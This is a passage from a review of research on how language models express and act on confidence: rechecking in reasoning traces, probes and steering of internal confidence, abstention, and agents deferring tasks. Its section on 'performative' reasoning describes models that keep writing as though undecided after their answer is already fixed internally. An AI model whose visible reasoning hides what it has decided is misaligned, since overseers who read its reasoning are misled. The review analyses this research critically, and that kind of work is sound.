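With the prompt, by contrast, the 7B model stopped checking its work in many GSM8K responses. It scored 91.2% with no restriction, 89.5% without the markers and 87.7% with the prompt. These scores are consistent with the checks mattering more than the words, although the prompt also changed the style of the whole solution. The prompt didn't reliably remove the words either, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it could make "wait" more frequent.

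Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, intervened on the activations just before the word "wait". As Fein and colleagues did for hedging, they derived a direction, in this case by comparing points where the model was about to write "wait" with similar points where it wasn't. They then strengthened or weakened it as the model worked, a technique known as activation steering. Strengthening it raised accuracy by 12% at best, and weakening it shortened the output by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. The internal state that leads to "wait" may also lead the model to check its work, which would explain why strengthening that state can help even though removing the word often does little harm.

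The habit also seems to predate reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found reflection in 0.6% of answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model trained only to predict text. When they gave it the start of a reasoning model's trace, up to the point where that model had written "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. Post-training could therefore have strengthened a pattern the model already had.

### Reading the answer before the model gives it

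If a model has already settled on an answer when it writes "wait", its doubt may be for show. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases by trying to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from unfinished traces. They used three methods:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's activations.
- A forced answer came from cutting the trace short and making the model choose at once.
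- A text reader, which was another language model, saw only the words so far and reported which answer the trace had committed to, if any.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model goes on writing as though undecided after its answer has become readable from its activations. Their measure compares how quickly the probe and the text reader improve as the trace goes on:

performativity = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the text reader's accuracy|.

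Accuracy here means how often a method predicts the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 at the start of a trace to 0.95 at the end, while the text reader's rises from 0.15 to 0.95. The slopes over the whole trace are 0.1 and 0.8, so the measure, which is the difference between them, is 0.7. If both methods rise from 0.3 to 0.9, the measure is zero. Boppana and colleagues first smooth the curves, then average the difference in slope over short segments of the trace.

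R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227, and forced answers gave a similar pattern. MMLU mainly tests recall, and the probe could often predict the model's answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer became predictable only as the working progressed. The measure compares rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed equally far ahead of the text reader throughout would also score zero. R1's activations could therefore still have revealed its GPQA-Diamond answers before its words did.

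"Performative" has a narrower meaning here than "performed" as defined above. It describes a model that doesn't disclose the answer it is leaning towards. Such a model could still be running a check that would have exposed an error.

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether reconsiderations appear when the model is unsure. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% confidence throughout. Reconsiderations made up about 1.5% of the steps in these traces and 3.3% in the others. The abstract states that reconsiderations and similar turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the model's belief shifts a lot. The data support a weaker claim, because reconsiderations were still almost half as frequent in the high-confidence traces as in the others. Harder questions might also produce both lower confidence and more reconsiderations without either causing the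 other.

Two of R1's traces show the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe predicted the same answer with more than 90% confidence throughout. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer based on Python 2. R1 then noted the difference between the versions, and its words and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

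The second pattern is hard to find in general. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 points in the probe's confidence and checked for a reconsideration within ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a jump as at other times, but this relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, the turning points in the text tended to come before the jumps. The results also changed substantially with the jump size and window length used, so they don't establish whether the words follow a change in the model's confidence or help cause it.

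In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues cut traces after every sentence and made the model answer each time. Confidence usually rose in one large jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. They call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. From then on the answer was essentially fixed, although the models continued to hedge and recheck.

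According to Scalena and colleagues, the position of the boundary depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a strong effect. The results may differ because Scalena and colleagues discarded every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and performative reasoning should be most common on those easy questions.

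They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction. With 20% of the numbers before the boundary altered, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came after it. With half of the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model still had all of its original working when the errors came after the boundary.

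The 72% figure also means that errors in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs. Some of the altered numbers may have been restatements of the answer, which the model could have copied without following the check. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing after the boundary can affect the answer.

The boundary can also be identified only in hindsight. If a late check had overturned the answer, the largest jump in confidence would probably have come at or after that check, and so would the boundary. So it is partly true by definition that the text after the boundary doesn't change the answer. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating this text as useless. It could still adjust the model's confidence or help with a later question.

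### When a confirming check is worth making

A model can check an answer only after it has one, so any trace that contains a check of the final answer will also contain text written after that answer first appeared. If the answer was right, a good check will leave it unchanged. We should therefore expect models to settle on answers early and confirm them often, whether their checks are useful or not.

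Suppose the model with the invoices adds up 1,000 of them and then checks every total, with these invented results.

| First total | Kept after the check | Changed by the check | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 910 | 10 | 920 |
| Wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| All | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

If each of the 60 changes to a wrong total gives the right one, the model ends with 970 right totals, up from 920. The check confirmed 93% of the first answers, much as in Kang and colleagues' data, but the number of errors fell from 80 to 30. In general, if a share e of first answers is wrong, and the check corrects a share c of those and spoils a share f of the right ones, accuracy rises by

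e × c − (1 − e) × f.

Here e is 0.08, c is 0.75 and f is about 0.011, so the gain is 0.06 − 0.01, or 5 percentage points. Whether that justifies 1,000 extra sums depends on how much a wrong invoice costs.

The same check can do harm on easier work. If only 10 of the 1,000 first totals were wrong, it would fix seven or eight of them and introduce errors into about 11 of the correct ones. This is a reason to worry about models that repeatedly recheck easy answers, even when the rechecking is real.

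The 930 confirmations in the original example are useful too. Before the check, each total had a 92% chance of being right. A confirmed total has a 98% chance, because 910 of the 930 are right. A bookkeeper could therefore rely more on the confirmed totals and recheck the others. If the model had simply written "Wait, is that right? Yes" after every total, the chance would have stayed at 92%. Both models would confirm nearly all of their answers, so counting changed answers hardly separates them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to see what happens when the first answer is wrong, for instance by inserting an error into the working.

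A model that could tell in advance which totals were doubtful could skip most of the checks. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping R1 on MMLU once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of its tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. Much of the later text on those questions added little to accuracy, and R1 did not stop by itself even though its activations contained enough information to identify most of that text.

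Repeated checks also tend to become less useful. After the first round, 20 of the 30 remaining errors are in totals that the model has already added up twice without finding the mistake. A third sum done the same way will probably miss most of them again. A trace with five reconsiderations may contain one useful check and four repetitions, and R1's three passes through the same four options look like repetition. This complicates training models out of performative reasoning, because a penalty on every check that confirms an answer would also discourage the useful first check.

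## Whether the words draw on an internal confidence signal

The probes on DeepSeek-R1 showed that a model's activations can contain information missing from its output. For example, they may contain a good estimate of the model's chance of being right, but the model may still write "I'm 95% sure" for an unrelated reason. To rule this out, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

### What probes and interventions can show

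A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer updates that token's activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to choose the next token. The activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict something, such as whether the answer is right. If it predicts correctness well on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use that information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) trained probes that could predict both correctness and stated confidence from activations at tokens where changing the activations had no effect on what the model stated.

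Interventions on a model's activations test whether it uses an internal confidence signal when it states its confidence. One is activation steering, as in the experiment on "wait". Another is activation patching, which copies the activations at one token and layer from one run of the model into another run. If the stated confidence in the second run changes to match the first, the copied activations contain something the model uses to produce its stated confidence.

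Different measures of internal confidence can also disagree. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths question to which a small Qwen model keeps giving the same wrong answer, although its activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated answers would class this as an honest mistake, whereas measuring it by the activations would imply that the model had some internal sign of uncertainty and didn't express it.

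### Confidence stored along with the answer

Suppose a user asks for the date of a treaty, gets "1912", and then asks how sure the model is. The model could work out its confidence at that point from the question and the answer, or it could retrieve an estimate it formed while answering. Kumaran and colleagues, in a separate study from the one on latitudes, call the first just-in-time computation and the second cached retrieval.

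The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt showed a question and the answer Gemma had given earlier, then a line break, then an instruction to rate the answer with one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Activations at the line break can't depend on the instruction, because it comes later. If they influence the rating, Gemma must have computed some estimate before it processed the instruction.

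The researchers first steered Gemma using the difference between its average activations on 25 correct answers it had rated highly and 25 correct answers it had rated poorly. Adding this direction at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break. We would expect this order if Gemma stores an estimate at the line break and retrieves it later.

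Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so that Gemma could no longer tell what the answer was. Its ratings fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer, and measured

recovery = (restored rating − corrupted rating) / (original rating − corrupted rating).

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). For example, if the rating had dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.27.

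In the most direct test, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that any copying causes. The text of the question and answer stayed the same, so the change in rating came from the copied activations. But those activations may include cruder information than a judgement of the answer, such as how obscure the question they came from was.

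The line break is also only one route from the answer to the confidence rating. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed. Kumaran and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may contribute, though they think retrieval is the main one. The prompt also begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, which may hint that an assessment is coming, so it is less certain that models store confidence in an ordinary chat.

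The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for the most part, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, overwriting the activations at the line break had no effect, apparently because its reasoning trace contained the same information.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored estimate only reflects how probable the answer's tokens were when Gemma wrote them. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and the line-break activations explained another 38%. Intervening on the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, did not change the ratings. The researchers conclude that Gemma evaluates the answer separately from producing it. A model that does this could notice an error after making it, which it could not do if its confidence only reflected the token probabilities.

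However, a richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate. The extra 38% is variance in the ratings, not in whether the answers were right. Gemma's ratings were no better at identifying errors than the average probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Whatever else went into the ratings may have included biases, such as the extra confidence that models have in their own answers.

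These ratings depend on an internal signal related to correctness, so they are not merely a matter of style. Unprompted hedges may not depend on such a signal. Kumaran and colleagues made sure the answers contained no hedges, because they wanted to study confidence rather than hedging.

### A circuit that raises stated confidence

A model could have a useful confidence estimate and still exaggerate it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that cause this. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then had each model rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers and replaced each with the correct one, as if the model had given it. In some cases confidence fell sharply after the replacement, and they traced which parts of the model accounted for the drop.

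In Qwen, nearly all of these parts were in layers 24 to 35 of 36 and were feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In Llama, they also included two attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing the strongest 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total in either model, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Eight of the ten most important parts in Qwen were the same on all three sets of questions.

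Replacing a model's answer with a different one can lower its confidence even when the replacement is correct. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". Changing this to the correct "politician" lowered its confidence, as did changing it to "priest" or "board game". Across the Qwen sample, the average drop was 8.50 on the researchers' scale for true answers, 7.71 for plausible wrong ones and 8.68 for unrelated phrases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a similar claim about stated confidence in general.

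But a model that wrongly represents Feilden as an architect should be less confident in the correct answer, "politician". The experiment selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. In the cases the researchers set aside, where it raised confidence, the ten most important parts were entirely different. The circuit therefore shows how the models produce confident errors, but it doesn't show that their confidence is unrelated to the truth in general.

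Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten parts to reduce overconfidence. The table shows the effect on Llama for one set of questions, PopQA.

| Steering strength | Calibration error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 points | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 33.8 points | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 19.6 points | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 points | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 points | 0.161 |

From 0.5 to 0.6, calibration error kept falling but squared error rose. Squared error also increases when confidence stops separating right answers from wrong ones, so the extra steering probably weakened that separation and made Llama more like the uniform model. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would test this. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the best setting lowered calibration error from 28.1 points to 18.8 in Qwen and from 17.1 to 7.4 in Llama. Adjusting the stated numbers with Platt scaling, a simple formula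 fitted on questions with known answers, gave a lower calibration error in all four comparisons.

The circuit is therefore useful mainly as an explanation. It is largely separate from the circuit Qwen uses to recall facts, and the two share only three of their top ten parts. Zhao and colleagues take this separation as a sign that stated confidence doesn't report factual uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's ratings don't depend on the activations that produce the answer, and took this as a sign of genuine self-evaluation. Separation fits both readings, since a separate process could catch errors or miss them. The relevant measure is how well the process's output tracks correctness, and Gemma's ratings tracked it moderately well.

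### Directions for hedged wording

Ordinary hedges also have an identifiable internal cause. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B factual questions with a prompt that encouraged them to express uncertainty. Another model scored how uncertain each answer sounded. They then took the average activations for the questions with the most doubtful answers and subtracted the average for those with the most assertive answers. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made the models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

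This shows that the direction can control the wording, but not that the model's own uncertainty normally controls the direction. Ji and colleagues therefore compared how uncertain the answers sounded with how much repeated answers differed in meaning. For Llama, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA, so its wording seems to reflect its uncertainty on some questions and not on others. The PopQA correlation is low partly because Llama declined 42.8% of the questions, and repeated "I don't know" answers sound as uncertain as possible but all have the same meaning.

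Ji and colleagues then adjusted the direction for each question so that the wording matched the spread of repeated answers. Confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of Llama's replies. Only about a third of this drop came from wrong answers that now contained a hedge. Most of the rest came from refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The direction evidently affects whether the model declines to answer as well as whether it hedges.

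Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied doubt at a finer scale in Qwen3-4B, using short stories that either settle a question or leave it open. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The correct answer is then that the pencil might be in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the correct answer is that the pencil is in the blue box.

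Mazzaccara and colleagues broke the activity of layers 20 to 29 into features, patterns that are easier to interpret than single activations, and found 20 that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Amplifying these features by a factor of 2.5 corrected 32 of the 34 replies in which Qwen had wrongly given a definite answer to an open story. Where Qwen had hedged correctly, suppressing the same features cut its hedging from 99% of replies to none. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features changed nothing. They infer that the model expresses certainty by default unless a small set of features is strong enough to override it.

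The same features had less effect on other ways of expressing doubt. Tripling them turned 30 of 82 unwarranted answers into "I don't know", but corrected only one of 241 confidence scores on a five-point scale. Qwen gave the top score an average probability of 95% in those cases, so the features could lower that probability slightly without changing the score Qwen stated.

The stories test whether a conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the model remembers a date correctly. The researchers also amplified the features only where Qwen had been too definite, so these tests don't show whether it would have started hedging on settled stories too. A separate test, which asked whether various events were possible, is mildly reassuring because amplifying the features made Qwen sound less certain about both probable and improbable events, but more so about improbable ones.

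### Whether the model fails to report what it knows

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B, before post-training, would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and its predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions (cosine below 0.04).

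Perpendicular probes can still carry the same information. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0, but their outputs also rise and fall together. So the low cosine doesn't show that the model's stated confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

Miao and Ungar also compared directions based on average activations. The cosine reached 0.26 when the model was prompted only to state its confidence, and −0.63 when it was prompted to answer and state its confidence together. The negative value is worrying because it suggests that activations associated with high stated confidence are also associated with wrong answers.

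Probes also have an advantage over the model's own words because they learn from answers that researchers have graded. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a forecasting model recovered well-calibrated confidence before the model began to reason, while its stated probabilities were distorted. The paper calls this a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. But training on graded answers may explain part of the probes' good calibration, so a fairer comparison would use the same answers to recalibrate the model's stated probabilities.

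### Whether post-training supplies only the words

A model without post-training, such as the Classical Chinese one in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, offers a way to separate the signal from its expression. The researchers measured its internal uncertainty by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token),

which is high when the model finds a text improbable. They wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that attached a fictional act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. The average perplexities were 31.3, 74.7 and 132.8.

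During training, the ratio between invented and real events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 on a smaller set of prompts. Over the same period, expressions of doubt on unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend. The model used such expressions as formulas of humility, not to mark its ignorance. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* concludes that a model gets the internal signal from predicting text but needs explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to express it.

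The growth in the signal is uncertain because it rests on three prompts per group. Perplexity is also a poor measure of ignorance. The question "What is the internet?" had a perplexity of about 4,300 in Classical Chinese, while a question about artificial intelligence in the traditional question-and-answer form had a perplexity of 65. Neither subject appears in the old texts, so the form of the question affected perplexity far more than its unfamiliarity did. Invented history also had a lower perplexity than the researchers' general set of Classical Chinese prompts, which averaged 229, so a model that hedged whenever perplexity was high would hedge on ordinary prompts but not on the invented history.

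The model is also small and specialised, with 318 million parameters and training data made up of histories, poems and sutras. The researchers repeated the tests on seven older English and Japanese models with up to 1.56 billion parameters. Including their own, six of the eight models assigned a lower probability to invented history than to real history, but none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The largest, GPT-2 XL, hedged on 4.7% of unfamiliar questions and 2.7% of familiar ones. The two groups had only 20 and 10 questions, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers counted doubt by searching for set phrases, which would miss less conventional wording.

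None of the eight models had any post-training, so the experiment can't show what post-training adds. Miao and Ungar took directions for stated confidence from models before post-training and applied them to the post-trained versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this could lower average stated confidence from 88% to 11% or raise it to 96%. The post-trained model had evidently kept at least part of an earlier mechanism for stating high or low confidence, which suggests that post-training doesn't have to create the means of expressing doubt from scratch.

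Together with the finding that answer probabilities are usually better calibrated before post-training, this makes it likely that pretraining and post-training each affect both the confidence signal and how the model expresses it. Learning to predict text seems to supply much of the signal and, in larger models, some means of expressing it. Post-training can then change how readily the model expresses doubt, and can make the signal better or worse.

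### Disconnected and biased readouts

A stated confidence can go wrong in two ways even if the internal signal is good. As a simplification, let s be the internal signal and write

stated confidence = a + b × s.

If b is zero, the readout is disconnected, because the stated confidence is the same whatever the signal. If b is positive but a is too high, the readout is biased. Suppose the signal is 60% for one answer and 90% for another, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The stated confidences are then 92% and 98%. Both are too high, but they are in the right order, and someone who knew the formula could recover the 60% and 90%.

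A disconnected display is fully performed. A biased display, such as Gemma's ratings, partly meets the second condition for being functional because it depends on an internal signal. The hedges of GPT-2 and the Classical Chinese model look disconnected, although the tests were weak. Llama's hedges seem connected on TriviaQA but much less so on PopQA, so a single model can need both descriptions.

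Bias can also be so strong that readers can't tell whether stated confidence is connected to the internal signal. On a five-point scale, 92% and 98% confidence both round to 5. Similarly, when researchers amplified Qwen3-4B's uncertainty features, its expected score fell slightly, but its stated score almost never changed. Using a finer scale or reading the probabilities behind the stated score might help detect such small changes.

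A developer can correct ordinary bias by relabelling the stated numbers or by weakening the parts of the model that inflate them. But if the words don't draw on the internal signal, the developer has to connect them to it, either through training or from outside the model. Miao and Ungar did this from outside by using a probe to estimate the chance of a right answer and then steering the stated confidence to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

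## Whether confidence governs what the model does next

A model could state its confidence accurately and still act as if it were certain. If the model in the visa example had acted on its doubt, it would have looked up the treaty date, asked the user or left the field blank instead of submitting the form.

Action is a stricter test of doubt than wording because a model may lose nothing by hedging, whereas abstaining gives up any chance of being right and searching takes time and money. But a model that looks up every date is no more selective than the uniform model, so its caution isn't evidence of doubt. Researchers therefore need to show that a model behaves differently when its confidence is low, and preferably that changing its confidence changes its behaviour.

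### Abstaining on multiple-choice questions

The most direct evidence comes from a four-phase experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They took 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA and gave each one four options, one of them correct. At first the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale. The models couldn't abstain yet, so neither measure could reflect a decision to do so.

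They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o took it 56.6% of the time. To find out whether confidence explained these choices, the researchers fitted a logistic model,

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × ease.

Ease (the paper calls it difficulty) is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. If β₁ is negative, higher confidence makes abstaining less likely. The model is as likely to abstain as to answer when z is zero, which happens at

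confidence = −(β₀ + β₂ × ease) / β₁.

For Gemma 3 27B, β₀ is 2.692, β₁ is −5.575 and β₂ is −0.837. At the average ease of 0.66, the threshold is (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66) / 5.575, or 38%. Gemma usually answers when its confidence is above this threshold.

GPT-4o's reported threshold is 77%, but this figure depends on which predictors the formula includes. With confidence as the only predictor, β₀ is 2.746 and β₁ is −4.871, so the threshold is 56%. Adding the question's topic and its similarity to Wikipedia articles, which averages 0.28, raises the threshold to (3.923 + 0.342 × 0.66 − 0.412 × 0.28) / 5.263, or 77%. In both versions, GPT-4o shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as confidence rises. Near the threshold, 10 more points of confidence lower its chance of abstaining by only about 12 points.

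| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Right among questions answered | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67% |

The accuracy figures for answered questions are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper reports higher figures for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%), which don't match those shares.

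Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions about ten times as strongly as ease, similarity to Wikipedia or any single measure of topic. This is evidence against GPT-4o simply abstaining on certain subjects. It could still be following a narrower rule, such as abstaining when a question contains a rare name. The topic measures captured only 23% of the variation in a small model's representation of the questions, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions.

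Gemma's activations provide better evidence against such a rule. They contained no usable information about either measure of confidence at the end of the question, before the options appeared, but they predicted both measures after the options. Gemma's confidence therefore depended on how it processed the options, which a rule about rare names in the question wouldn't need. But the activations after the options also predicted abstention well beyond what the two confidence measures could explain, and the researchers don't know what this extra information is.

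Abstaining improved accuracy by only 2 to 9 points. GPT-4o would have got 363 of the 1,000 questions wrong if it had to answer, and it gave 134 wrong answers when it could abstain. It abstained on roughly 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, so most of its abstentions withheld a correct answer. These percentages are rough because they assume that its preferred option stayed the same when it could abstain, and that option changed on 18% of the questions. Even so, GPT-4o's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, while its abstentions did so with an AUROC of about 0.55 by the same estimate. It would have avoided more errors by abstaining only on its least confident answers.

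### Changing the confidence and changing the rule

To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations. They chose 50 questions that Gemma answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They derived a steering direction from the two groups and applied it to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

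They then estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given confidence. They attributed another 39% to a direct effect that neither change explained. The figures add up to more than 100% because the underlying model is nonlinear, so they are more useful for ranking the routes than for dividing up the effect.

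The 67% is also less informative than it looks. Gemma abstains when the abstain option has the highest probability, and the researchers' measure of shifted confidence includes that probability, so the measure was bound to account for much of the change in abstaining. The steering direction has a similar weakness. The researchers also used the probability of abstaining to choose the two groups of questions, so part of the direction may simply represent "choose option 5". A direction taken from the earlier phase, which had no fifth option, would have avoided this, but the researchers chose to derive it in the setting where they applied it, as is usual in work on steering.

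In the last phase, they left the activations alone and changed the instructions. The prompt told the model to abstain if it was less than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Both the instructed threshold and the model's earlier confidence affected what it did. For GPT-4o, the two mattered about equally, and the threshold at which it was as likely to abstain as to answer was roughly

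T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

If a model followed the instruction exactly, the threshold T at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o reached this even point at a threshold of 46%, so it would usually abstain even if the prompt told it to answer when more than 60% sure. By the same formula, it would usually abstain below 54% confidence even with the threshold at zero, where the instruction never calls for abstaining. DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction exactly, with an even point of about 76% at 80% confidence.

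How often Gemma abstained depended a lot on the wording of the instruction. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. So a model may have a usable confidence signal and act on it with one wording of a request but hardly at all with another.

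Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the answer probabilities. This is surprising because the stated ratings were poor guides to accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models evaluate their own answers separately, and that this contributes to abstaining. The estimate that Gemma appears to store just after its answer could play this role. But a general tendency toward caution, only loosely related to accuracy, could also produce both low ratings and frequent abstentions. A model's stated confidence would then be consistent with its abstentions even though neither identified errors well.

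These results come from a setting that made abstaining easy. The models chose from a list, and only DeepSeek had room to write out its reasoning. The prompt for free abstention included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The models may therefore have abstained on some questions because no option looked right, rather than because they were unsure. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions even with this encouragement, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. All the models are old by current standards, and none was a reasoning model.

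### Giving an agent its own test scores

An agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools, can ignore its doubts at many points. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 models would hand over work that they were likely to get wrong. It first gave them questions in eight subjects, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and classed a subject as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The models then worked on two-part tasks, with each part from a different subject. They could do a part themselves, use a tool or defer to someone else.

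The main measure is the confident failure rate,

weak-subject parts that the model did alone and got wrong / all weak-subject parts.

| What the model received | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 60.0% |
| Its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside software that enforced the scores | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that models have some information about their weaknesses but don't act on it, and that developers should enforce limits from outside the model. The second row is his best evidence. Even if the models had no information about their weak subjects beforehand, the prompt supplied it, and they failed just as often. An explicit instruction helped somewhat.

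The fall to 14.3% is much weaker evidence, because most of it follows from how a confident failure is defined. The software takes weak-subject parts away from the model, and a part the model never attempts can't count as a confident failure. In a separate comparison where the software took away all of them, the rate was exactly zero. A fairer measure is the share of parts that end up right after a helper handles the ones taken away. That share rose from 37% to 72% with a perfect helper, and to 47% with a helper who was right 50.2% of the time, the accuracy Wang observed in a follow-up test. The software also took away about half of all parts, and the model would not have failed 39% of those.

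The claim that the models had self-knowledge to begin with is also poorly supported. It relies on the "MIRROR gap", the average absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. Wang reports that the gap is positive for all 16 models, but an absolute difference can't be negative. A change in accuracy between two formats also doesn't show that a model knows which questions it will miss. Wang also measured confidence in five ways, including bets, skipped questions and hedges. For the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between these measures ranged from −0.06 to 0.36.

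His comparison of routing methods suggests that poor self-knowledge may explain much of the failure. Without routing, the confident failure rate was about 63%. Sending away 48.4% of the parts at random would have lowered it to about 33%, and sending away the same number according to the model's confidence lowered it to 31.7%, hardly better than chance. If confidence predicted failure so poorly, even a model that acted on it perfectly would have gained little.

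Other problems make the exact figures unreliable. Wang worked alone, and language models wrote the questions. He had not finished checking the answers to the agent tasks when he submitted the paper, so some may be wrong. Failed calls to the models left 28% of the agent data missing. Counting the missing data as wrong reduces the improvement from enforcement to 55.5%, and a wider set of assumptions gives a range of 12% to 78%. The paper gives the headline improvement as 76% in some places and 62% in another. One model, DeepSeek V3, has a failure rate of 100%, which looks more like a fault in the data than a real result.

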